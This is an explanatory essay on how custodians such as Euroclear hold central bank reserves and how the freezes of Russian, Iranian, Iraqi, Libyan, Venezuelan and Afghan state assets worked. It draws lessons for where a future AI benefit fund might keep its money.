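# The freezing of Russia's central bank reserves and the custody of AI benefit funds

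## Who controls an asset held by a custodian

Russia's central bank still owns the reserves that Western governments froze in February 2022, roughly $300 billion in bonds, deposits and other claims, but it cannot spend any of them. The bonds still earn interest, which goes into the central bank's accounts. The institutions that keep those accounts refuse the central bank's orders because local law forbids them to obey. A single company, Euroclear Bank in Brussels, holds about €185 billion of the money, according to *The Euroclear Saga* by the Belgian journalist Jan Balliauw (2026).

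The difference between owning an asset and controlling it also matters for an AI benefit fund, a pool of money or shares set aside to distribute gains from advanced AI widely. Such a fund would have to keep its assets with an institution subject to some state's law, and keep paying people for decades, through wars and changes of government that nobody can foresee.

### Why central banks keep reserves abroad

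Foreign reserves are the foreign-currency assets and gold that a central bank keeps to make payments abroad and support its currency. Russia's central bank can sell euros and buy roubles if the rouble is falling faster than it would like, or supply dollars if importers cannot find them. To do this, it needs assets it can sell or withdraw in large amounts within a day, which in practice means deposits and the government bonds of big economies.

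A central bank can keep gold in a vault at home, but it effectively cannot do the same with a euro deposit, because the deposit is a debt owed by a bank, and banks settle such debts among themselves through accounts at the euro area's central banks. A government bond is a promise by the state that issued it, and the record of who holds it is usually kept in that state or at one of a few international depositories. Storing a copy of the account statement in Moscow would not move the assets. Central banks therefore keep reserves abroad mostly because they want other countries' money, but they can choose which countries and institutions hold the reserves.

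### What Euroclear does on an ordinary day

A custodian holds assets for their owner and carries out the owner's instructions. It collects the interest, delivers what the owner sells and keeps the record. A central securities depository records who holds securities and settles trades in them. When a state issues €1 billion of bonds, the depository makes sure that the entries in investors' accounts add up to exactly €1 billion from that day on. Lieve Mostrey, then Euroclear's chief executive, told Balliauw in 2024 that the company was in a way "the notary or the accountant of the financial markets".

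Euroclear Bank does both jobs. Some bonds are created in its own books, including many Eurobonds (bonds sold outside the country whose currency they use). Others have their primary record at a national depository, where Euroclear Bank has an account and holds them for its clients. Its limited banking licence lets it keep clients' cash and lend to them briefly so that trades go through. According to Euroclear Bank's *Annual report 2025*, around 1,800 financial institutions use it to reach some 51 markets in 42 currencies, and it holds about €21 trillion for them. The wider Euroclear group, which includes the national depositories of Belgium, France and several other countries, had more than €45 trillion in custody in mid-2026, according to Euroclear's *Results for the first half year ended 30 June 2026* (2026).

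Central banks are among the clients, and before 2022 there was nothing odd about Russia's being one of them.

### One bond, from purchase to cash

Suppose that a central bank buys €100 of French government debt. The bond pays €2 a year and matures in three years.

The buyer needs €100 in its cash account at Euroclear Bank, and the money gets there from another bank through the euro payment system. Buyer and seller each send an instruction. Euroclear Bank matches the two, checks that the seller has the bond and the buyer has the cash, and changes both sets of entries at the same moment, so neither side can end up with nothing. The transfer is then final. Before that point, the bank sending the €100, the central bank whose payment system carried the money, or Euroclear Bank itself could have stopped the transfer by refusing to carry out its part. Finality matters for freezes because a ban applies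 only to what is still in the account when it takes effect.

Two sets of books now separate the central bank from the debtor on its bond. The French depository's books show that Euroclear Bank holds a block of the issue, and Euroclear Bank's books show that €100 of the block belongs to the central bank. *CPMI-IOSCO Disclosure Framework 2022* (2023), Euroclear Bank's self-assessment against international standards, describes strong legal protection for clients. Under Belgian law, the clients who hold a given bond through Euroclear Bank co-own the whole pool of it. The bonds never become part of Euroclear Bank's estate, so if it went bankrupt, its creditors could not take them and each client could reclaim its share. A client's own creditors cannot attach its account either, so a company with an unpaid judgment against the central bank could not seize the bond at Euroclear Bank.

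All of that protects the owner against insolvency and private claimants, but not against the legislature. Belgium can change or override its own rules, and a European Union regulation binds Euroclear Bank directly. The National Bank of Belgium has more routine powers as Euroclear Bank's overseer and supervisor, a role it describes in a 2024 overview of the securities trade. It can set conditions on how Euroclear Bank does business, but the ban on serving a particular owner comes from sanctions law.

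After a year France pays the first €2. Its treasury pays the interest on the whole issue and does not ordinarily need to know which investors hold bonds through Euroclear Bank's block. France could default on every investor, but to withhold payment from one foreign central bank it would need the help of an institution further along the chain. The French depository could hold back the payment due to Euroclear Bank, but that would affect every client in the block. The payment next reaches the National Bank of Belgium, where Euroclear Bank has the account it uses for trades in the French market. The National Bank could in principle refuse to move the money. Finally Euroclear Bank credits €2 to the owner's cash account. If a central bank holds its bonds through a commercial bank instead of having its own account at Euroclear Bank, one more institution could refuse to pass on the money, perhaps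 under the law of yet another state.

That credit changes the nature of the asset. The strong protection covers only securities. Cash becomes the property of Euroclear Bank, and the client has an unsecured contractual claim for the same amount. In effect, the central bank has lent Euroclear Bank €2.

At the end of the third year France pays the last €2 and repays the €100. The bond disappears from both sets of books and France owes nothing more. If the owner has been unable to give instructions all this time, and Euroclear Bank pays no interest on the balance, the position develops like this:

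| Moment | Bond in the account | Cash balance | Who owes the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | €100 | €0 | France |
| After the first coupon | €100 | €2 | France, and Euroclear Bank for €2 |
| After the second coupon | €100 | €4 | France, and Euroclear Bank for €4 |
| After the third coupon and redemption | none | €106 | Euroclear Bank alone |

The cash normally stays only briefly, because the owner buys another bond or asks for the money, and Euroclear Bank pays on request. A blocked owner can do neither, so the balance grows. As a result, a company whose business is record-keeping came to owe sums typical of a large commercial bank. At the end of 2025 its balance sheet stood at €222 billion. Euroclear Bank attributed €195 billion of that to sanctioned Russian assets, including those of owners other than the central bank, which left €27 billion for the rest of its business. The €21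 trillion of securities in custody are not on the balance sheet because they belong to the clients. Мамаев (2026), in *Euroclear в 2026 году получил 3,6 млрд евро процентных доходов от активов*, reported for the Russian state broadcaster's website that the Russian part had reached €204 billion out of €244 billion by the end of September 2026.

That growth can be misleading, because when a €100 bond matures, Euroclear Bank's balance sheet grows by €100 but the owner is no richer. Euroclear's *Results for the first quarter ending 31 March 2026* (2026) attributes the continuing rise to coupons and redemptions owed to sanctioned clients. Belga News Agency's *Frozen Russian assets at Euroclear pass 200 bn euro mark* (2026) instead attributes it to investment income that Euroclear adds back to the blocked account, but the company's report on its own books is the better guide here.

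Courts can also stop or compel payment, but their power depends on where the custodian and its assets are. A Belgian court has authority over Euroclear Bank because it is a Belgian company. A court elsewhere can give judgment against Euroclear Bank, but the winner can enforce it only against assets the bank has in that country or in another that recognises the judgment. Russian claimants sue in Russia for the rouble equivalent of what Euroclear Bank has blocked and enforce the judgments there. Euroclear Bank thinks it is very likely to lose such cases.

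### The currency of an asset and the place where it is held

The currency of an asset and the place where it is held can give power over it to different governments. The French example doesn't show this because every institution in it was in the European Union.

When a dollar Eurobond is recorded at Euroclear Bank in Brussels, a Belgian or European ban can stop the owner from selling it. American authorities can block dollars entering or leaving Euroclear Bank, including the bond's coupon, because Euroclear Bank generally reaches national payment systems through correspondent banks, which are local banks that hold accounts for it. They have less physical control over a dollar payment between two Euroclear Bank clients, because Euroclear Bank debits one account and credits the other in its own books, and no money moves in New York. American sanctions law may still apply to such a payment.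 If a central bank keeps a French bond with a custodian in New York, an American order is enough to freeze it, even though the debtor and the currency are European.

The custodial jurisdiction is the state, or union of states, whose law binds the custodian and can forbid it to follow the owner's instructions. A central bank that sells dollars for euros and leaves the euros with the same custodian changes its exposure to the government behind the currency, but not to the custodial jurisdiction. A chain of custodians can involve more than one such jurisdiction. Before Euroclear Bank holds bonds through a foreign depository, it obtains a legal opinion on local law that covers, among other subjects, whether anyone there could attach or freeze the bonds.

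Euroclear Bank invests the blocked €106 at low risk. Where it can, it deposits cash with a central bank, using the National Bank of Belgium for euros and the Bank of England for sterling. Otherwise, it lends the money for short periods against collateral, buys highly rated bonds, or converts the cash into euros through currency swaps. So in the euro case, the National Bank of Belgium owes Euroclear Bank €106, and Euroclear Bank owes its client €106.

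### Freeze, use of proceeds, confiscation and escrow

A freeze, or immobilisation, is a ban on moving or using assets that leaves their ownership unchanged. France still pays the €106, and Euroclear Bank still accepts it and credits the owner, but the bank does not carry out the owner's instructions. Lifting the ban restores the owner's control, but the owner cannot recover investment opportunities it missed during the freeze.

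If Euroclear Bank invests the blocked €106 at 2 percent, it earns €2.12 a year. This is separate from the €2 coupon on the French bond, which Euroclear Bank credited to the owner. The cash belongs to Euroclear Bank, so the return on it is Euroclear Bank's income. The EU treats the net amount as windfall profits, meaning the net income a depository earns on cash that accumulates because frozen assets cannot be paid out. Taking most of that income for Ukraine, as the EU has done since 2024, is a use of proceeds, and Euroclear Bank still owes the owner the full €106. Interest on sanctioned Russian assets came to €5 billion in 2025, according to Euroclear's *Results for the year ending 31 December 2025* (2026), and The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026) puts the contribution to Ukraine for that year at €3.3 billion.

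Confiscation is the permanent taking of ownership. While the bond exists, a confiscating state can order Euroclear Bank to move the €100 entry into the state's own account. After redemption, confiscation is harder because of the two debts. If the state takes the €106 on deposit at the National Bank of Belgium, Euroclear Bank loses its asset but still owes €106 to the old owner, unless the same law cancels that debt and courts in other countries accept the cancellation. If the debt survives, Euroclear Bank bears the loss. Its equity at the end of 2025 was €7.6 billion, against €195 billion tied to sanctioned Russian assets. Kommersant's *Глава Euroclear допустила, что бельгийцам придется платить за российские активы* (2026) reports that Valérie Urbain, who now runs Euroclear, told the newspaper Le Soir in November 2026 that no level of equity would let the company withstand a unilateral confiscation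 or a forced transfer. She has an obvious interest in saying so, but these figures support her claim. She added that Euroclear's shareholders, who include the Belgian state, would be next to bear the loss.

In an escrow, a third party holds assets and releases them when agreed conditions are met. For example, the owner of the €106 and a state with a claim against it might both instruct a bank to hold the money until a tribunal rules on the claim, then pay whichever of them wins. An escrow can look much like a freeze because the owner cannot touch the money in either case. But the parties to an escrow agree on the conditions of release beforehand and neither can change them alone, whereas a government imposes a freeze without the owner's consent and decides when to end it.

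Two rules of international law limit what one state may do with another's property. State immunity restricts the power of a state's courts and enforcement authorities over another state and its property, and it gives central bank assets particular protection because they serve public functions. The law of countermeasures lets a state respond to another state's breach of international law with an otherwise unlawful act, but only to end the breach, not to punish the other state. The state should therefore choose, as far as possible, a countermeasure it can reverse.

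## Frozen state assets before 2022

Before 2022, governments and custodians had blocked the foreign assets of Iran, Iraq, Libya, Venezuela and Afghanistan. In four of the five cases, a change of government or a dispute over who the government was made it harder to decide whose orders the custodian should obey.

### Iran: release through an escrow

On 4 November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. Ten days later, after an Iranian minister announced that the country would withdraw its deposits from American banks, President Jimmy Carter froze the Iranian state's assets. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president block foreign property during a declared emergency. The order covered about $12 billion. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which keeps accounts for foreign central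 banks, held some of this in gold and securities. American commercial banks held most of the rest, much of it in foreign branches.

The foreign branches of American banks faced conflicting laws. English law ordinarily obliges a bank in London to repay its depositor, but American law now forbade American banks to repay Iran. Iran's central bank sued in London, but Iran and the United States settled before the court decided which law prevailed.

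By late 1980 neither side wanted to perform first. Iran would not free the 52 remaining hostages in return for a promise, and the United States would not hand over money while Iran still held them. Algeria acted as go-between. The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981), the main text of the Algiers Accords, set out this sequence:

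1. The United States moves Iranian assets to a central bank acceptable to both sides, into an account in the name of Algeria's central bank. They chose the Bank of England.
2. Algeria's government certifies to its own central bank that the 52 Americans have safely left Iran.
3. Algeria's central bank then instructs the Bank of England to transfer the assets.
4. Until Algeria certifies the departure, either side can withdraw on 72 hours' notice. If the United States gives notice and the hostages leave within the 72 hours, the transfer still goes ahead. If they don't, or if Iran is the one to withdraw, the assets go back to the United States.

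Once the money reached London, neither Iran nor the United States could move it alone. Both had to trust Algeria to certify honestly and depended on Britain, whose Parliament or courts could in principle have stopped the Bank of England from paying.

Nearly $8 billion in assets reached the escrow on 20 January 1981, and the hostages left the same day. Iran received only about $2.9 billion of it at once. According to the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's *A15 doc 802-T-Award (20 August 1986)*, the Bank of England sent $3.667 billion back to New York to repay loans to Iran from groups of banks that included American ones. It kept about $1.4 billion more for disputed debts to American banks. Warren Christopher, the chief American negotiator, later explained that Iran wanted all its overseas deposits back, which would have left its bank creditors unprotected. The escrow, he said, let Iran formally recover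 the deposits while the creditors were sure of payment (quoted in a separate opinion from the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, 1986).

The loan repayments left a surplus, and by March 1986 the New York Fed held $485 million of it, including interest. Iran asked for the money back. The United States replied that its promise to restore Iran's financial position was only a preamble, and that the two governments should negotiate over the surplus. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which the Accords had created in The Hague, held that the promise was binding and that the United States could not keep money the agreed purposes did not require. It also held that the transfer to London had not by itself restored Iran's position, because Iran had to be able to dispose of its assets freely and could not do so while a foreign central bank held them under another central bank's instructions.

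Deposits at American banks inside the United States were handled differently. Half of each payment went to Iran and half to a Security Account for paying Americans who won claims against Iran at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, until that account reached $1 billion. A Tribunal document describes the August 1981 agreement that put the account with a Dutch settlement bank, again with Algeria's central bank as escrow agent. According to the treaty text on the Dutch government's site Overheid.nl, the Netherlands gave the banks running the account immunity from jurisdiction, so an outside creditor could not sue them to get the money.

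Iran had promised to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. It stopped doing so in late 1992, and in 2000 the Tribunal found it in breach. The money already in the account was safe, but further deposits depended on Iran's willingness to make them.

A later American freeze ended in confiscation. In 2012 the United States blocked the Iranian central bank's property again, including about $1.75 billion in bonds. The central bank held these bonds through Clearstream, a Luxembourg depository similar to Euroclear, which in turn held them at Citibank in New York. Congress passed a law making the bonds available to victims of attacks that American courts had blamed on Iran, and the US Supreme Court upheld it in 2016.

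### Iraq: a fund under an occupying power

The United States and other governments froze Iraqi state assets in August 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The freezes were still in place when American and British forces overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003. As that war began, President George W. Bush confiscated about $1.7 billion of Iraqi state money in American banks. Congress had given presidents this power in 2001, but they can use it only when the United States is in armed hostilities with a foreign country or has been attacked.

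Iraqi money frozen elsewhere needed another legal basis. On 22 May 2003 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1483 by 14 votes to none, with Syria absent (Acronym Institute, *End of the Sanctions Era*, 2003). The resolution required states to transfer the former government's frozen funds to a new Development Fund for Iraq, except where a court or arbitrator had already given someone a claim on them. The Fund also received Iraq's oil revenue. Iraq's central bank formally held the Fund, and the Fund's main account was at the New York Fed. Supporters of moving Russia's accounts later cited this transfer as a precedent.

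The Coalition Provisional Authority, the administration that the occupying states ran in Baghdad, decided how to spend the Fund's money, not Iraq's central bank. It had to consult an interim Iraqi administration but did not need its consent. UN News' *Security Council approves interim arrangements, UN role in Iraq, lifts sanctions* reported that the Authority would spend at its discretion on humanitarian needs, reconstruction and other costs, and that an international board would audit the Fund. The board's members came from the UN, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the Arab Fund for Economic and Social Development, and they could examine payments but not refuse them. In January 2005 the American inspector general for the reconstruction found that the Authority had lacked adequate controls over $8.8 billion it had passed to Iraqi ministries.

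The Council took more care to protect the money from creditors. Iraq owed well over $100 billion from Saddam Hussein's rule, and any lender with a court judgment could have tried to seize a cargo of oil or the money from its sale. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1483* (2003) therefore gave Iraqi oil special legal protection until the end of 2007, and the Council extended similar protection several times, until mid-2011. The Fund also had immunity, and a separate American order barred creditors from seizing its account in New York. The Council still required Iraq to keep paying 5 percent of its oil proceeds into a compensation fund for victims of the 1990 invasion. Iraq made the last payment in early 2022, bringing the total to $52.4 billion.

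Control passed to an Iraqi government in June 2004. After the Development Fund closed, Iraq still kept its oil revenue at the New York Fed, as an ordinary client of a custodian subject to American law. In January 2020, after Iraq's parliament voted to expel American troops, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US government had warned Iraq it could lose access to the account.

### Libya: frozen capital and free interest

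In February 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's forces fired on protesters, the UN Security Council froze his and his family's assets. In March it extended the freeze to Libya's central bank and to the Libyan Investment Authority, the country's sovereign wealth fund. EU regulations applied the freeze directly in Belgium, where Euroclear Bank held about €16 billion for the Authority and one of its subsidiaries.

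Gaddafi had lost the capital by September 2011. The Security Council then began to release the money, and by the end of the year Libya's central bank had access to its reserves again. Under Resolution 2009 of 16 September, however, the sovereign wealth fund's assets abroad that were frozen on that date would stay frozen, for the later benefit of the Libyan people.

The resolution did not settle what should happen to income that arrived later. Belgium's treasury concluded that a coupon paid in, say, November could not have been among the assets frozen in September, so it was not frozen. In the earlier example, the owner could not sell the €100 bond or collect the €100 at maturity, but could still receive the €2 of interest each year. On this basis, Euroclear Bank paid interest and dividends to the Libyan fund's accounts elsewhere until 2017, when a Brussels investigating judge ordered the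 seizure of the Libyan assets and the payments stopped.

A UN panel of experts monitoring the Libyan sanctions concluded in 2018 that the payments had broken the freeze. The panel had a good argument, because the Council's first Libyan resolution had allowed banks to add interest to frozen accounts only if the interest was also frozen, and nothing in Resolution 2009 clearly changed that. Belgium could answer that the government whose conduct had prompted the freeze no longer existed, so the income was going to a lawful owner. But from 2014 Libya had two rival governments, each with its own candidate to run the fund, and an outsider could not easily tell who would spend the income.

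The fund's capital stayed frozen for many years after Gaddafi's death. In January 2025 the Council kept the freeze in place but let the fund reinvest frozen cash in low-risk assets, provided that the earnings also stayed frozen. Until then, some of the cash had been losing value to inflation because the fund could not reinvest it.

### Venezuela: two boards and one vault

The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. The gold is still in London because two groups claimed to speak for the Venezuelan bank; Britain never froze it under sanctions law. The gold was worth about $1.95 billion when the dispute reached the UK Supreme Court in 2021, and about $4 billion in September 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*.

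Accounts differ on when the Bank of England first refused to release Venezuela's gold. bne IntelliNews' *Venezuela's Bank of England gold to be routed through US Treasury accounts* (2026) dates the refusal to 2018, when the Bank turned down a withdrawal request, citing rules against money laundering. The Reuters report dates it to early 2019 and connects it to Britain's change of position on who was Venezuela's president. Both can be right, since a bank may first delay a payment for one reason and later find a stronger one.

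The UK Supreme Court set out the facts in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"* (2021). Nicolás Maduro claimed victory in a May 2018 presidential election that Britain considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the opposition-led National Assembly declared its own president, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country, and Britain recognised him on 4 February. Guaidó appointed a rival central bank board that July. Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for breach of contract in May 2020 because the Bank would not follow its instructions on the Venezuelan gold it held. The Bank had received conflicting instructions from the two boards and asked the court which to obey. Deutsche Bank had a similar problem with about $120 million it owed Venezuela's central bank from a gold swap, and paid the money to court-appointed receivers.

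Maduro had much the stronger claim in practice, but the UK Supreme Court held that this was irrelevant. His government ran at least a large part of the country's administration, and Britain kept its ambassador in Caracas and refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. Under the one voice principle, however, English judges must accept the British government's statement about who a foreign head of state is, and its statement of February 2019 clearly recognised Guaidó. A second rule, the act of state doctrine, stops English courts from questioning what a foreign executive does within its own territory. Since Guaidó was president in English law, his appointments to the board were acts of the Venezuelan executive.

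That left the Maduro board with one possible argument. Venezuela's highest court had declared Guaidó's appointments void, and the act of state doctrine does not protect an appointment from the judgments of the country's own courts. The Supreme Court sent this question back to the Commercial Court, which refused in 2022 to recognise the Venezuelan judgments. The Court of Appeal agreed in June 2023. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency are acts of a foreign state* explains that the judges found the Venezuelan rulings assumed Guaidó was not president, which an English court could not accept.

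By then Britain had withdrawn its recognition of him, with effect from 5 January 2023, when his interim government dissolved. The withdrawal did not undo his earlier acts. Claypoole, Devendra and Taylor (2023) note in *What Venezuelan Gold Fight Means For UK One Voice Doctrine* that the opposition kept his central bank board after abolishing his post. So the Commercial Court had to decide how to treat two rival boards, one appointed by a president whom nobody now recognised and the other by a president whom Britain had never accepted.

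American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became interim president. The United States recognised her government, according to Phenomenal World's *Producing Scarcity* (2026). Britain did not. Yvette Cooper, the foreign secretary, told the House of Commons on 5 January that the Bank had based its decision on successive governments not recognising the Venezuelan regime (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She called the Bank independent, and in September her ministry added that the government was not a party to the case. Both statements are true, but they understate the government's influence, because under the 2021 judgment a Foreign Office statement about who is president can strongly influence who controls the gold.

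In September the *Financial Times* reported that the Rodríguez government and the opposition were close to a settlement that would move the gold to the New York Fed. The government would gain legal control of the gold and could borrow against it, including for rebuilding after two earthquakes in June, but could not sell it right away. In August an opposition deputy had described a related plan, under which the assets would pass through US Treasury accounts and Venezuela would get them only after agreeing on spending plans and oversight. A move to New York would give the United States the power that Britain now has. Under the Federal Reserve Act, the New York Fed can rely on the US secretary of state's certification of who may operate a foreign government's account, and in January 2019 the State Department used this procedure in favour of Guaidó.

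The Bank of England told Reuters that it could not act until the parties went to court and obtained an English ruling on who had authority over the account. The gold was still in London on 28 October, when Rodríguez demanded its return and said that it belonged to Venezuelans, not the Bank, according to Jamaica Observer's *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold* (2026). The Bank has never claimed to own the gold. Rodríguez also told her foreign ministry and attorney general to begin the necessary proceedings, De La Cruz (2026) reported for Venezuelan state radio in *Venezuela demands to the Bank of England the return of gold reserves*.

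### Afghanistan: half the reserves in a Swiss foundation

When the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, Afghanistan's central bank had about $9 billion in reserves. Some $7 billion of this was at the Federal Reserve, including $1.2 billion in gold, according to posts by the bank's departing governor quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *IMF Stops Funds to Afghanistan, Reserves Blocked from Taliban*. American officials immediately announced that the Taliban would not get any of it. The United States did not recognise the Taliban as a government and already had it under terrorism sanctions. In February 2022 President Joe Biden formally blocked the central bank's property in the United States under the same emergency law Carter had used.

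Biden set aside $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's money for the benefit of the Afghan people and left the rest in New York, where families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 were trying to seize it. They had court judgments against the Taliban, which had sheltered al-Qaeda. In February 2023 a federal judge rejected their claim to the central bank's assets, holding that state immunity protected them. He also held that he could not treat the money as the Taliban's without in effect recognising the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, a decision the US constitution reserves for the president. The families appealed. The judge's reasoning about recognition is close to the British one voice principle, but here it kept the money away from private creditors.

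The other half went to the Afghan Fund, a foundation that the United States and Switzerland helped set up in Geneva in September 2022. The fund's assets were moved to an account at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel, which serves central banks and has unusual legal immunities. Pajhwok's *No decision yet on disbursement of Afghan assets* quotes Shah Mehrabi, one of the foundation's trustees, as saying that the transfer took place in November. The foundation's task is to protect the money and make targeted payments that support Afghanistan's economic stability. Its trustees are an American official, a Swiss official and two Afghan economists, one of them a former central bank governor.

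The Afghan central bank cannot give the foundation instructions. In 2022 American officials said the bank would get money only once it was free of political interference and had safeguards against money laundering (Such TV, *US sets up Swiss fund for Afghan reserves*). The United States then paid for an audit of the bank, but the results did not persuade the Treasury to support releasing the funds (Reuters, *Exclusive-Audit fails to win U.S. backing for release of Afghan central bank funds*, 2023). The foundation is Swiss and its account is in Basel, so the assets have left American custody, but the American government still has a large say through its seat on the board.

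The trustees have preserved the money well, at least in dollar terms. The Afghan Fund's *Statement* (2026) reports assets of $4.11 billion at the end of 2025, up from $3.94 billion a year earlier. The trustees have been much slower to set up a way to spend the money. The board approved the foundation's disbursement policy only in June 2026, nearly four years after the foundation was created.

### Whose wrong, and who could end the block

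| Case | Conduct behind the block | Who then decided on release |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, 1979 | The owner's government backed the seizure of American hostages | Algeria, on terms both sides had agreed |
| Iraq, 1990 | The owner's government invaded Kuwait | The Security Council and the occupying powers, after that government fell |
| Libya, 2011 | The owner's government attacked its own people | The Security Council, after that government fell |
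| Venezuela, 2018–19 | Britain rejected the owner's presidential election | An English court, bound by British recognition |
| Afghanistan, 2021 | An armed movement overthrew the government that had built up the reserves | The United States, and a foundation with an American trustee |

Iran is the only one of the five cases in which a freeze worked as a bargaining tool throughout. The government that owned the money had also taken the hostages, and it could get some of the money back by releasing them. Under the law of countermeasures, pressure is supposed to work this way. In Iraq and Libya the offending governments fell, so freezing the money could no longer influence them. The Security Council continued to control it to protect it from creditors, fund reconstruction or keep it for a future government, which burdened the offenders' successors and their citizens.

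Venezuela and Afghanistan do not fit the law of countermeasures, because Venezuela had not wronged Britain and Afghanistan's central bank had done nothing to the United States. Both banks lost control of their reserves because foreign governments would not accept the people giving orders in their name. An owner can therefore lose the use of its reserves without breaking any rule if there is a coup or a disputed election while its money is abroad. An AI benefit fund would have trustees instead of a president, so the nearest equivalent is probably two rival boards giving instructions to the same custodian.

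Russia's case in 2022 was closer to Iran's than to the others, because the government that owned the reserves was undisputed and had itself started the war. But the United States froze Iran's assets after its own citizens were taken hostage, while the states that froze Russia's reserves were responding to an attack on Ukraine. Carter could offer to return Iran's money in exchange for the hostages, whom Iran could release in a day. Nobody in 2022 had a comparable bargain to offer Russia, or an intermediary like Algeria that both sides would trust to hold the money.

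## The freeze of February 2022

Russian troops invaded Ukraine on Thursday 24 February 2022. Two days later, the leaders of the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and the European Commission issued the *Joint Statement on further restrictive economic measures* (European Commission, 2022). They promised to remove selected Russian banks from SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment messages, and to stop Russia's central bank from using its reserves to soften the effect of sanctions.

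The statement had no legal force, and it warned Moscow in advance. But the main payment systems for dollars and euros close at weekends, so Russia could do little in response. On Monday the EU and the United States put the promised measures into law.

### What each government forbade

The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/334* (2022) prohibits transactions related to managing the central bank's reserves and assets, including transactions with anyone acting on the bank's behalf or at its direction. The EU did not put the central bank on its list of people and companies whose assets are frozen, but the ban has much the same effect on an account at Euroclear Bank. Selling or transferring a bond is a transaction, so Euroclear Bank has to refuse. The regulation applies directly in every member state, so Belgium did not need to pass its own law. A national authority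 can allow an exception only if the financial stability of the EU or of its own country strictly requires it, and it must immediately tell the other member states and the Commission that it intends to do so.

The American ban is worded more broadly. *Directive 4 (As Amended) Under Executive Order 14024*, issued by OFAC, the Treasury office that runs American sanctions, forbids "United States persons" from taking part in any transaction involving the central bank, the finance ministry or the National Wealth Fund, which holds Russia's savings from oil and gas. The 2023 amendment left the original prohibitions unchanged. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Prohibits Transactions with Central Bank of Russia* (2022) explains that the ban immobilised Russian assets in the United States and those held by American persons elsewhere. In 1979 an American freeze with the same reach abroad had led Iran to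 sue in London, but this time Britain was imposing its own ban.

On the Monday, ministers said in the UK government's *UK Statement on Further Economic Sanctions* that they would stop British persons from making financial transactions involving the same three Russian bodies. The rules that followed are a little narrower. The UK government's *The Russia (Sanctions) (EU Exit) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2022* (2022) prohibit anyone from providing those bodies with financial services for managing reserves and assets, if the provider knows or has reasonable cause to suspect who the client is. A minister signed the regulations at 11.30 on Tuesday morning (UK government, 2022). Canada had acted on Monday, immediately banning any transaction between Canadian financial institutions and Russia's central bank (Government of Canada, *Canada and G7 partners prohibit Russian Central Bank transactions*,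 2022).

Japan had not signed the Saturday statement but joined on Tuesday, as The Paypers' *Japan freezes Russia Central Bank's assets* (2022) reported. Japan put the central bank on its list of sanctioned persons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that nobody may take deposits from listed persons, hold assets in trust for them or lend to them without specific permission.

Switzerland was the slowest to act. On 28 February it adopted two earlier EU sanctions packages, which did not include the ban on managing reserves. The Swiss Federal Council's *Ukraine* (2022) announced on 4 March that transactions with the Russian central bank were no longer permitted, but the Council's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland* (2023) dates the ban on managing its reserves to 25 March. If the later date is right, a Swiss bank may have been free to carry out some Russian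 orders for nearly four weeks after the EU acted, though it is not publicly known whether any did.

### The reserves on the eve of the invasion

Russia's reserves stood at $643.2 billion on 18 February 2022, according to Interfax's *Central Bank to stop disclosing data about reserve structure* (2022). The last full breakdown is for 1 January, in the central bank's annual report, *Годовой отчет Банка России за 2021 год* (2022). It covers $481.4 billion in foreign currency and $131.5 billion in gold, or $612.9 billion in total. The reported total reserves for that date were about $18 billion higher. The difference is probably mostly special drawing rights, a reserve asset created by the International Monetary Fund. Russia received $17.5 billion of these in August 2021, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia's reserves ended 2021 at an all-time high of $630.5bn* (2022).

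The annual report divides the $612.9 billion by place as follows:

| Place | 1 January 2021 | 1 January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Gold in Russia | 23.3% | 21.5% |
| China | 14.2% | 16.8% |
| Germany | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| France | 10.2% | 9.9% |
| Japan | 12.7% | 9.3% |
| United States | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| United Kingdom | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| International organisations | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.7% |
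| Austria | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Other countries | 8.0% | 5.8% |

Belgium is missing from these figures, although Euroclear Bank, which is based there, held more of the reserves than any other foreign institution. "Place" in them means the country where the debtor is registered. The debtor is the state or company that issued a bond, or the bank that took a deposit, so a German government bond held at Euroclear Bank counts as German. Anyone who used the figures to judge which governments could block the money would have overlooked Belgium, the most important of them.

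In June 2021, government bonds were the largest part of the reserves at 38 percent, while deposits and account balances made up 24 percent, according to an asset management report from the Bank of Russia (2022). The bonds have since been maturing into cash at Euroclear Bank, as in the €100 example.

### From dollars to euros, yuan and gold

Russia had seen the danger of sanctions and reduced the dollar's share of its reserves. At the end of 2013, shortly before Russia annexed Crimea, dollars made up 41.6 percent of the central bank's currency and gold assets, gold 8.3 percent and the yuan zero. By the end of 2021, the dollar share was 10.9 percent, gold 21.5 percent and the yuan 17.1 percent. The biggest single move came in the spring of 2018, when the United States sanctioned several Russian tycoons and their companies. The central bank shifted about $100 billion out of dollars within a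 few months, mostly into euros and yuan.

In an April 2022 release from the Bank of Russia (2022), the bank's governor, Elvira Nabiullina, described the result as two safety cushions. One was for an ordinary financial crisis, when Russian companies and banks want dollars and euros. The other, made up of gold and yuan, was for a political crisis in which Russia might lose access to most reserve currencies. The bank kept all of its gold in its own vaults inside the country. According to a summary of the year's work by the Bank of Russia (2022), it still held dollars and euros, despite the risk of sanctions, because supporting the rouble required the currencies in which Russians mainly traded and borrowed.

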